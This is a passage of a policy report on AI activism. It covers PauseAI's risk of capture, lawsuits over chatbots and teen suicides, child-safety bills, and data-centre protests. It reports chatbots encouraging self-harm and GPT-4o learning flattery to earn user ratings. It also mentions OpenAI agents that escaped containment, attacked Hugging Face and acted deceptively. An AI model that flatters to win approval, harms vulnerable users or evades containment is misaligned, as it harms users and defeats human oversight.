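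If half of PauseAI's members care most about harms other than extinction, an opponent can more easily divide the group by offering those members separate concessions. Age checks on chatbots might satisfy some of the parents, and cheaper electricity some of the neighbours of a data centre, which would leave PauseAI with the members who joined because they fear extinction.

Da Rui accepted that the threat is real and that PauseAI has to show its plan is sound. Her first defence is a demand so clear that people will notice if anyone alters it. Fournes likewise argued that a movement is harder to capture if it formed around one precise request. Da Rui's second defence is a structure that divides power between the centre and the local groups, so that nobody can take over the whole by winning over one person. Finally, PauseAI stays out of party politics and teaches its volunteers to expect attempts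 to mislead them.

An Australian director described one occasion when this last defence worked. A volunteer had suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another national group, who had worked on climate campaigns, pointed out that companies could abuse such guidelines and gave examples of greenwashing, in which businesses exaggerate their environmental virtues. This is a single anecdote from a supporter, but it suggests that recruiting people with other causes can help, because the climate movement has had decades of practice at recognising sham concessions.

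Another commenter replied that the same objection applies to any attempt to regulate AI, since every attempt needs political support that someone could try to capture. The railway example concerns the capture of a regulator, which can happen whether or not a popular movement asked for one. The original objector answered that the danger may still vary in degree, since quiet diplomacy gives outsiders less to capture. That may be true, but quiet diplomacy could not supply the public support that Bricmont asked for.

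PauseAI's safeguards are better suited to protecting its message than the treaty it wants. The global organisation can take its name away from a chapter that starts campaigning about something else, but it has no such power over negotiators, who could add a last-minute exemption for "safety research" and still call the result a pause. Preventing that depends on careful drafting, which PauseAI mostly leaves to other organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI. Its members could help by refusing to celebrate a bad treaty, if enough of them understand the details. Those who joined over copyright or electricity bills may have less reason to study them.

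Another risk is that one side of politics adopts the cause and the other rejects it. A reader of Transformer who wants to stop the AI race feared that extinction would become one more item in a "lefty-activist omnicause", which would be useless for persuading a right-wing American government. PauseAI tries to avoid this, and its Brussels conference had speakers from four political families. Pull The Plug, its partner in the February march, does not seem to be trying as hard. The form for its demonstration on 5 December 2026, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs that people can join. Most conservatives, and anyone worried only about extinction, would have to tick "Other".

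Donors could also influence what these groups campaign on. Pull the Plug's organisers say they have an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, and members cannot judge that person's motives without knowing who it is. PauseAI Global had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and in mid-2026 had enough money to last until October, though it then learned of a donation that would cover about two more months. In late November, Gates wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that such groups remained badly underfunded and could put more money to use within weeks. Gates used to run one of these groups and is sympathetic to them, but PauseAI's finances support the claim. An organisation two months from closing will find it hard to turn away a donor who wants it to talk less about extinction, or only about extinction.

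## Children harmed by chatbots: lawsuits, laws and what they are taken to show

The parents who made chatbots' harm to children a public cause began by suing the companies, not by asking for a pause on training more capable models. Such a pause would do little for a child who already confides in a chatbot. Two cases drew most of the attention, Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI. Legislators responded with bills to protect minors, while a leading campaigner against superintelligence cited Raine as a warning that developers cannot control what they build.

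### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired both men and agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the company's technology.

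Garcia alleged that her son had spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. She told Congress that the chatbot had also posed as a licensed psychotherapist, and that the app had no way to alert an adult when a teenager spent too long on it. She claimed in her suit that the app did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself.

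Character Technologies argued that free-speech law protected it from some of these claims. Courts reportedly rejected that argument before the case ended (IBTimes UK, *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). Such a ruling lets a case continue but does not determine what caused a death. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" (filing quoted in Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms, and no jury considered the evidence.

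Character.ai announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, and in October 2025 it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A year later it filed for bankruptcy, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. By then Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued it too.

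Campaigners should be careful about claiming that lawsuits brought Character.ai down. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it had no revenue. The app may also survive, since the company said on 2 December 2026 that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won the auction for it and would keep it running.

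A group of states objects to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale because it includes users' conversations, some of which mention self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. More than 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belong to people who gave an age below 18, according to court figures in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The rest may include accounts of minors who claimed to be adults. On 3 December, state attorneys general asked the judge to delay the following week's sale hearing by seven days, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

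### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

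The Raines also argue that OpenAI could have prevented this. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that the company already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The parents of Bowen Wan have since made a similar argument about medical advice. Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice to stop her medication.

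OpenAI denies the Raines' allegations. It told the court that, to the extent the death could be attributed to any cause, Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT had contributed to it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve and acknowledged that its protections could become less reliable in long conversations.

In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate Raine with eleven other cases so that one court could manage them all. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. Courts usually appoint lead lawyers long before a trial.

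Most of these cases don't involve children. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated described eight, and only two concerned minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Three more concerned the deaths of adults aged 23, 26 and 48, whom a law keeping minors away from chatbots would not have protected.

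The coordinated cases focus on GPT-4o, which many people criticised as too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide that April, and his parents sued OpenAI in October. They say he had asked ChatGPT directly about suicide on 30 March, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before his death. If they are right, replacing GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

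### How many children, and how much harm?

About two-thirds of American teenagers use AI chatbots and three in ten use them daily, mostly for schoolwork and finding information. *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (Hinduja, 2026) takes these figures from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Companion use is harder to measure, because a homework assistant can become a companion. In a national study by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, 60 per cent of teenage users used conversational AI for friendship and 49 per cent for emotional support.

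Character.AI was built for companionship. According to the states' filing, its users spend an average of two hours a day on it, and it has about 12 million monthly users. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) puts that number above 20 million, so the size of even the best-known companion app is uncertain.

Nearly half of the teenage users in Hinduja and Patchin's study reported at least one harmful experience, which could be anything from misinformation and dishonesty to manipulation and the promotion of self-harm. A teenager who caught a chatbot inventing a date for a history essay and one whom a chatbot urged to hurt himself could both be counted. The total is therefore good evidence that chatbots often behave badly with teenagers, but poor evidence of how many teenagers they injure.

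Surveys of this kind cannot show whether chatbots damage mental health. Lonely teenagers may seek out chatbots, in which case heavy use would go with loneliness even if the chatbots were harmless or helped a little. Deaths are difficult to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose that 1,500 teenagers in a country die by suicide in a year, and that chatbots have no effect at all. If two-thirds of teenagers use chatbots, then about

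1,500 × 2/3 = 1,000

of those who died would have used one, and 450 would have used one every day. Many grieving parents would find conversations on a phone, and some of the conversations would be about death.

The conversations are still important evidence, because they record what the chatbot said. If it discouraged a boy from talking to his parents, it behaved terribly, whatever else was happening in his life. But the record can't show whether he would have lived without it. A jury can decide that question for one boy without a study of the whole population, because it only has to decide what is more likely than not. Legislators are making rules for millions of teenagers, so they also need to know how chatbots affect the rest of them, including any who told a chatbot something they would have told nobody else and then got help.

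Researchers could get better evidence from Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors. It was close to an experiment, because many teenagers lost a companion at about the same time for reasons unrelated to their own health. If loneliness and self-harm fell among them compared with similar teenagers on other apps, the case against companion chatbots would be much stronger. If both rose, legislators should worry about sudden bans.

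### What the laws require

California was the first state to act on a large scale. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter one. Common Sense Media and OpenAI each proposed a ballot measure for November 2026, then merged their proposals in January 2026. By June 2026 other states were increasingly adopting their own safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), while Congress debated several bills.

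| Measure | What happened | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. Known minors get a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Injured users can sue. |
| AB 1064, California | Vetoed in October 2025 | Companies could offer companion chatbots to children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting engagement above safety. |
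| Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposal, California | Merged in January 2026 | Age checks, parental controls, independent safety audits and no advertising aimed at children. |
| GUARD Act, federal | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026; awaiting a Senate vote in August | Companies must verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions. Chatbots must disclose that they are not human and hold no professional credentials. |
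| CHATBOT Act, federal | Approved by a Senate committee in August 2026 | Parents oversee children's use through family accounts and must consent to a teenager's. Companies must make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots assisting suicide. |
| Youth AI Privacy Act, federal | Approved by the same committee on the same day | No advertising to minors on chatbots, and by default a chatbot may keep a minor's personal information for only 30 days. |

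These measures reflect different ideas of what went wrong. SB 243 is based on the assumption that children will use companion chatbots, and it is meant to make the conversations safer. The GUARD Act rests on the view that no minor should have an AI companion. The CHATBOT Act leaves most of the decision to parents, which helps children whose parents are attentive and have set up an account. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* describes a duty to notify parents when a child is suicidal, but only if the child's account is linked to theirs.

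Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 because it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. His concern was reasonable, because a company can easily promise that its chatbot will not sell alcohol to a child, but it is much harder to show that the chatbot could never foreseeably encourage self-harm in any conversation, however long. A supporter of the bill could reply that if no company can show this, children shouldn't be using the product.

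Hinduja objects that the GUARD Act defines AI companions too broadly. He wants separate rules for apps that simulate a relationship, since a child who confides in an artificial friend is in a different position from one who asks for help with an essay. The distinction is sensible in general but fits the OpenAI cases badly. A law limited to companion apps might not have covered Mathias Habib's use of ChatGPT, for example. According to his family in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used it for nearly three years to ask about homework, cameras and hiking routes before his conversations turned to life and death.

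The 30-day limit in the Youth AI Privacy Act responds to another common complaint. Lawyers for the families in the ChatGPT cases say that the chatbot's memory of intimate details helped make users dependent. Senator Ed Markey, who wrote the bill, defended the limit as a guardrail against "effectively having a permanent memory for minors", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). But a chatbot with no record of last month's conversations may also fail to detect that a child has been getting worse for three months. The limit is probably still worth having for privacy, but it may not make a suicidal child safer.

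A bill that a committee has approved can still be far from becoming law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly covers social media, games and video, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 and then stalled in the House of Representatives. In 2026 the House passed a weaker version, which Senator Richard Blumenthal called "basically toothless" (Connecticut Public, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Almost all politicians want to protect children, but they can disagree about what companies should have to do.

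### From one chatbot to superintelligence

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks that Adam Raine's death is a warning about something much larger. He told the Guardian in September 2025 that the case pointed to fundamental problems with controlling AI, because its makers had not wanted a chatbot to treat a teenager this way, as Milmo (2025) reports in *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*. Written out as steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

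1. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage a suicidal teenager.
2. ChatGPT did so anyway.
3. OpenAI therefore cannot reliably control what its models do.
4. Developers will build far more capable systems by similar methods and will not control them any better.
5. A superintelligence that nobody controls could kill everyone.

Step 1 is very likely true, if only because such a death is a disaster for the company. The Raines allege step 2, and OpenAI disputes it. The argument mostly depends on steps 3 and 4.

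Soares supports step 3 by arguing that people "grow" modern AI systems instead of crafting them. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with him, also covers this contrast. Engineers train a model on enormous amounts of text, reward some answers and discourage others, and hope that it behaves well in conversations they never tested. They don't write code that tells ChatGPT how to answer a frightened boy. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations is good evidence for this account, since the company had tried to build those safeguards and had strong reasons to want them to last.

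The families' lawyers explain the same behaviour differently. In their request to coordinate the cases, they say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, constant invitations to continue and availability at any hour. On this account, much of ChatGPT's behaviour was intended, and the harm to vulnerable users was foreseeable. The copyright argument supports them. If OpenAI can stop its chatbot from reproducing a novel, it has at least some control over what the chatbot says, which raises the question of why it didn't use more of that control in these cases.

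The copyright argument is weaker where the danger emerged gradually over months, because a filter can check a chatbot's output against a known text, but recognising a slow slide into despair takes judgement. The argument is strong for those alleged failures in which a child stated the danger plainly, since a company can program a system to respond to a direct question. Mathias Habib, according to his parents, asked outright about ending his life.

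Garcia's case fits the lawyers' account better than it fits Soares's. Character.AI was supposed to play characters and keep people company, so a chatbot that acts as a devoted girlfriend is working as intended. Raine, the case Soares chose, suits his account better because OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant.

Both accounts are also partly true. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It later explained that it had begun giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other training that kept flattery in check. OpenAI chose to reward what users liked, and flattery was an unintended but effective way to earn that reward. People who work on alignment have long worried that a system will learn to satisfy the measure its makers gave it at the expense of what they wanted. The commercial motive matters too, because a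 company that charges for its product has a strong reason to reward whatever keeps people using it.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the companies' internal records could help to show which is right:

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers tried to prevent the behaviour and could not | Tests in which safeguards failed despite serious attempts to fix them | Independent testing before children get access, and a halt to more capable models if developers cannot pass |
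| The company built the product to hold attention | Targets for time spent, or safety fixes that managers rejected because they reduced use | Limits on addictive design, and liability for the harm |
| The company rewarded users' approval and the model learned to flatter | Training records showing that flattery rose with the reward | Audits of what companies reward, with published tests for flattery |

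The Garcia settlement kept any such records from being tested at trial. A verdict for the Raines might not resolve the matter either, because under strict liability a jury could find ChatGPT defective without deciding whether OpenAI had been unable to fix it or had not tried hard enough.

Step 4 is weaker than step 3. Even if companies could control AI well, one would expect some terrible failures from a product with so many users. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose, to use invented rates, that one user in a thousand is in crisis in a given week and that ChatGPT responds well 99.9 per cent of the time:

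700,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 700 bad responses a week

A few deaths among those conversations would be dreadful but not surprising. They would occur whether or not superintelligence is controllable, so they do little to show whether it is. Someone who put the chance that it is uncontrollable at 10 per cent, and thought such deaths certain in that case and 90 per cent likely otherwise, should raise their estimate to about 11 per cent on learning of the deaths.

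Soares could use this calculation to support his own case. A safeguard that works 99.9 per cent of the time might satisfy a regulator of chatbots, but it would be hopelessly inadequate for a system that could end humanity the first time the safeguard failed. This is a good point about how reliable a superintelligence would have to be, but it depends on other arguments that such a system would want to harm us or resist correction, and the chatbot cases don't supply those. OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o, and as far as anybody knows the model did nothing to prevent it.

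The lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 cover both harm to children and the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their containment. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to build dependency. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about agents that acted deceptively or broke into computers, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

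The states make a more modest version of the shared-cause argument, one that does not require them to prove that AI is uncontrollable. They accuse OpenAI of releasing one model after another with too little testing while telling the public that its products were safe. If that is true, it could explain both a chatbot that harms a child and an agent that attacks a company. A court can address both by punishing false claims, and perhaps by requiring better tests. A company that tested thoroughly and told the truth would satisfy the attorneys general, but Soares thinks that even such a company should not build superintelligence.

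### Parents and the people who fear extinction

In his statement about the lawsuit, Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, rejects the idea that AI as a whole is a threat. "AI is beneficial to humanity," he said. He expects it to help cure cancer and raise productivity, and asks why it needs to talk to children at all. In LBCI's report, he blames his loss on OpenAI's freedom to talk to children: "I can no longer talk to mine." He wasn't answering Soares and may never have heard the argument. But a campaigner who told him that his son's death was a reason to stop building more powerful AI would be asking him to oppose something he hopes will save lives.

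Garcia's testimony to Congress also concerned a product, an app without protections for her son. A company could add those protections without slowing its research. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which brought her case and many of those against OpenAI, say they want to apply traditional product liability to technology companies. This approach works best if the companies could have made a safer product. A lawyer who told a jury that nobody knows how to control these systems would give up one of the best arguments against OpenAI, that it knew how to protect children and chose not to.

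The parents have visible influence in Washington, whereas campaigners against extinction have no victims to bring to a hearing. Mothers who blame social media for their children's deaths chanted at a rally in May 2026 for the Senate to take up the Kids Online Safety Act, and Blumenthal called the parents "our most important advocates". Senator Ted Cruz thanked them as parent advocates before the committee voted on the chatbot bills.

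Some organisations that also worry about advanced AI have joined the parents' cause. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy, among the bill's supporters. It also lists the American Federation of Teachers and Concerned Women for America's legislative committee, which agree on very little else. Such a broad coalition is useful to anyone who wants Congress to pass any AI regulation.

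The coalition behind the bill would be much harder to keep together for a pause in AI development. Cruz said the bill "helps ensure America leads the world in developing and deploying AI responsibly". He supports it partly because it lets companies keep building AI while parents control what their children use. Groups that fear extinction can work with him honestly on family accounts and crisis referrals, provided they don't count his vote as a step towards stopping superintelligence.

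The Habibs' own demands come closer to what those groups want. Besides damages, the family wants children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party has verified that it is safe. Campaigners against superintelligence similarly demand that developers prove future systems safe before releasing them. A parent can support that rule for chatbots and children while welcoming AI that could cure cancer. An independent body that learned to test a chatbot's behaviour over months of conversation would also have skills essential for testing more dangerous systems.

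## Data centres: climate, water and local opposition

Many people who campaign against data centres object to the buildings that chatbots run in but not to the chatbots themselves, unlike parents who sue over what a chatbot told their child. Data centres cause a small share of the world's emissions but can transform the town next to them, so the case against them is much stronger locally than globally.

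### Electricity and emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that was 17 per cent more than in 2024, and the total will roughly double to 950 TWh by 2030. These totals include data centres that have little to do with AI. Those that specialise in AI used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the agency expects their use to triple by 2030.

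Data centres took 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects about 3 per cent in 2030. It also projects that their emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. Dividing by the electricity they use gives an average:

175,000,000 tonnes ÷ 485,000,000,000 kWh ≈ 0.36 kg per kWh

At that rate, 950 TWh would already produce about 340 million tonnes in 2030. If data centres keep growing after that, the 2035 projection of 350 million tonnes can be right only if their electricity becomes cleaner. That amount would be about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity, and below 1 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions, since electricity accounts for well under half of the total.

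A climate campaigner can accept these figures and still oppose new data centres, because emissions need to fall and a gas plant that opens next year may run for decades. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) describes a data-centre campus in Utah where Caterpillar is installing four gigawatts of gas generators, more than the power demand of Austin, Texas. If they ran at full power all year, they would produce about 35 TWh, or 7 per cent of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA thinks between 15 and 27 gigawatts of gas generators could be running on data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. If many more companies build their own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection, the projection of cleaner electricity will look optimistic.

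AI may also save energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres may use in 2030. But the estimate depends on industry overcoming the barriers to wider use of AI, and most of the saving would not come from the chatbots and video generators that campaigners complain about.

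### Bills, water and air

A large data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million, according to slides by the IEA (2025). The IEA also expects data centres to cause nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand. The effect on a town that hosts one is much larger than data centres' 1.5 per cent share of global electricity use suggests.

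Residents often complain first about their bills. PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, runs a market that pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. International Business Times' *AI Data Center Protests Spread Across 42 States* reports that the price in this market rose from about $29 to about $329 per megawatt-day, and that independent monitors attribute much of the rise to data centres. For a household that adds 2 kilowatts to the peak, the yearly cost would go from

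0.002 × $28.92 × 365 ≈ $21

to

0.002 × $329 × 365 ≈ $240

if suppliers passed on all of it. The IEA points out that data centres do not have to raise prices. On a grid with spare capacity, a large and steady customer helps to pay for power lines that already exist, and everyone else's bills can fall. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, calls the public's fears about energy and water "disproven". That is wrong about electricity in places where supply is tight.

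The water complaint varies even more from place to place. A proposed data centre in California's Imperial County, a desert, could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. That would supply about 2,400 households using 300 gallons a day each, a serious demand on a dry district but a small one on a river that supplies several states. The Climate and Community Institute cites a Bloomberg count of more than 160 AI data centres that opened in three years in parts of the United States with high competition for water, 70 per cent more than in the previous three years. The count is good evidence that companies build in dry places, but weaker evidence of how much water they take, because some cooling systems use far less than others.

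Air pollution is another local harm, and it often affects people who already live with polluted air. The podcast Computer Says Maybe features KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution, who accuses Elon Musk's company xAI of polluting the air of historically Black neighbourhoods with its supercomputer. An article on strategy in Common Dreams cites an estimate that air pollution from American data centres will cause $20 billion a year in health costs by 2028.

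Measures that help a data centre's neighbours may not help the climate. If a company moves a project from a suburb to an empty plain and runs it on gas, the suburb avoids the noise and fumes, but carbon dioxide emissions may increase. Buying wind power while staying in the suburb lowers the company's emissions but doesn't reduce the noise for neighbours.

### Does one person's chatbot use matter?

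Many climate campaigners feel guilty about using AI, or think their colleagues should. *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (Pollex, 2026) surveyed 152 people, most of them staff of American climate organisations. Of these, 83 per cent worried about the environmental impact of climate advocates using AI, as did 64 per cent of daily users. A third of respondents never used AI for work. One said an organisation had dismissed somebody partly for using ChatGPT against its policy and partly because the work was poor.

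The IEA's figures suggest that ordinary text queries add very little to electricity demand. A simple query typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same length of time. If AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. But generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. A task that took 1,000 times as much would use the same energy as asking twenty questions a day for fifty days. People who disagree about whether "using AI" harms the climate may have different uses in mind.

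Helping to stop a data centre achieves more than giving up chatbots. Companies build data centres because they expect customers, so every subscriber encourages them, but one subscriber's influence on an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year is tiny. If 1,000 residents share the credit for stopping a data centre that would have used as much power as 100,000 households, each has prevented the electricity use of 100 households, provided the company doesn't build it somewhere else.

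Pollex found that 71 per cent worried about their reputation, which was another reason for abstaining. Opponents can easily mock a group that fights a data centre with leaflets written by ChatGPT.

### From town meetings to Congress

In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres (Milman, 2025, *More than 200 environmental groups demand halt to new US data centers*). Common Dreams cites a poll in which support for a data centre near one's home fell from 43 per cent in August 2025 to 21 per cent eight months later.

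A Gallup poll in March 2026 found 71 per cent of Americans opposed to an AI data centre in their area, against 53 per cent opposed to a nuclear power plant. According to Waging Nonviolence, opponents of data centres most often mentioned the environment, and also complained that nobody had asked for the community's consent. Emerson College found 42 per cent against a local data centre and 34 per cent in favour. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 14 per cent would support one, but the question concerned AI projects for companies such as Meta and xAI, which may have reduced support. The polls show that data centres are unpopular, but 71 per cent should not be treated as a precise measure of opposition.

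The group that turned this anger into a national protest began in the AI safety movement. Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the centre gave it a loan. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* recounts how the group launched with separate coalitions for left and right, then became purely conservative in April under Amy Kremer. Kremer is a veteran of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement of 2009, and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Under her, Humans First turned to data centres. (Transformer's main funder has also given the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million, which the article discloses.)

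On 18 July 2026 Humans First coordinated protests in 142 places in 42 states, according to the organisers. Most of the gatherings that the Polish broadcaster TVN24 could see online had a few dozen people, according to its report *Amerykanie w ponad 140 miejscach protestowali przeciwko centrom danych*. If the average was 50, about 7,000 people took part, many times more than marched with PauseAI in London, though spread thinly. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, protesters stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke chanting "We want water, not AI!", according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both among the protesters. None of those the reporter spoke to seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name.

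Local governments have responded faster than Congress. By mid-2026, more than 69 places had banned or paused data centres. Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, adopted a one-year ban on large new data centres after residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stops state environmental permits for those able to use 50 megawatts or more. The order exempts hospitals, research centres and educational institutions. The pause lasts up to a year while officials write standards for electricity, water, air and noise. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the state will lift it once those standards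 are final. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, but the governor's team said the bill was complicated and she wanted to act sooner.

The most far-reaching proposal is a bill, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly ended the moratorium, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report published by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

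### Where extinction comes in the list

The campaigns name many of the same harms, but they differ in whether they mention humanity's survival at all.

| Campaign or measure | Harms named | Demand or terms | Place of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups' letter, December 2025 | Threats to the economy, environment, climate and water | National moratorium | Not one of the four threats |
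| Humans First protests, July 2026 | Bills, water, pollution, infringement of liberty | Openness, union jobs, protection of resources, developers who keep their promises | Not among the protest's demands |
| New York's order, July 2026 | Bills, water, noise | Pause until the state has standards | Left to other legislation |
| Protests during the August 2026 recess | Water, air, children, schools, jobs | Politicians who refuse technology companies' money | Organisers say they are not afraid of AI |
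| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill, March 2026 | Jobs, democracy, privacy, emotional wellbeing, environment | Moratorium until Congress passes a broad AI law | Warnings of catastrophe open the bill; survival ends Sanders's list |

Kremer's example is the most revealing because an organisation devoted to preventing extinction helped to create her group. She has argued to members of Congress both for AI safety and against data centres. But the demands in *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, are all about construction. She said that she did not support moratoria like New York's. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped to found Humans First and later left, was never convinced that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings could inspire a movement even if they were exaggerated.

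The August protests brought together the two present harms that this report follows. In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI* has two authors, one fighting a data centre in Michigan and the other a high-school student worried about her classmates' mental health. They joined the same campaign because they blame the same companies and the politicians who take those companies' money. A campaigner against extinction could join them on the same grounds, though the slogan "We are not afraid of AI" would be awkward for that campaigner.

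Sanders sometimes raises extinction risk first and sometimes after other harms. When he announced the bill, he listed AI's effects on the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional wellbeing and the environment before human survival, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. The bill's findings, however, begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe, including Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". Sanders also called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. His campaign connects data centres to human survival more clearly than the others do, because construction could not resume until Congress had dealt with AI itself.

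New York shows that a state can act on both kinds of harm at once without making either depend on the other. On the day Hochul stopped the permits, she also announced an office that would begin by looking at the regulation of advanced AI, including a way for developers to report serious safety incidents. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) describes this as a first step in carrying out the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models.

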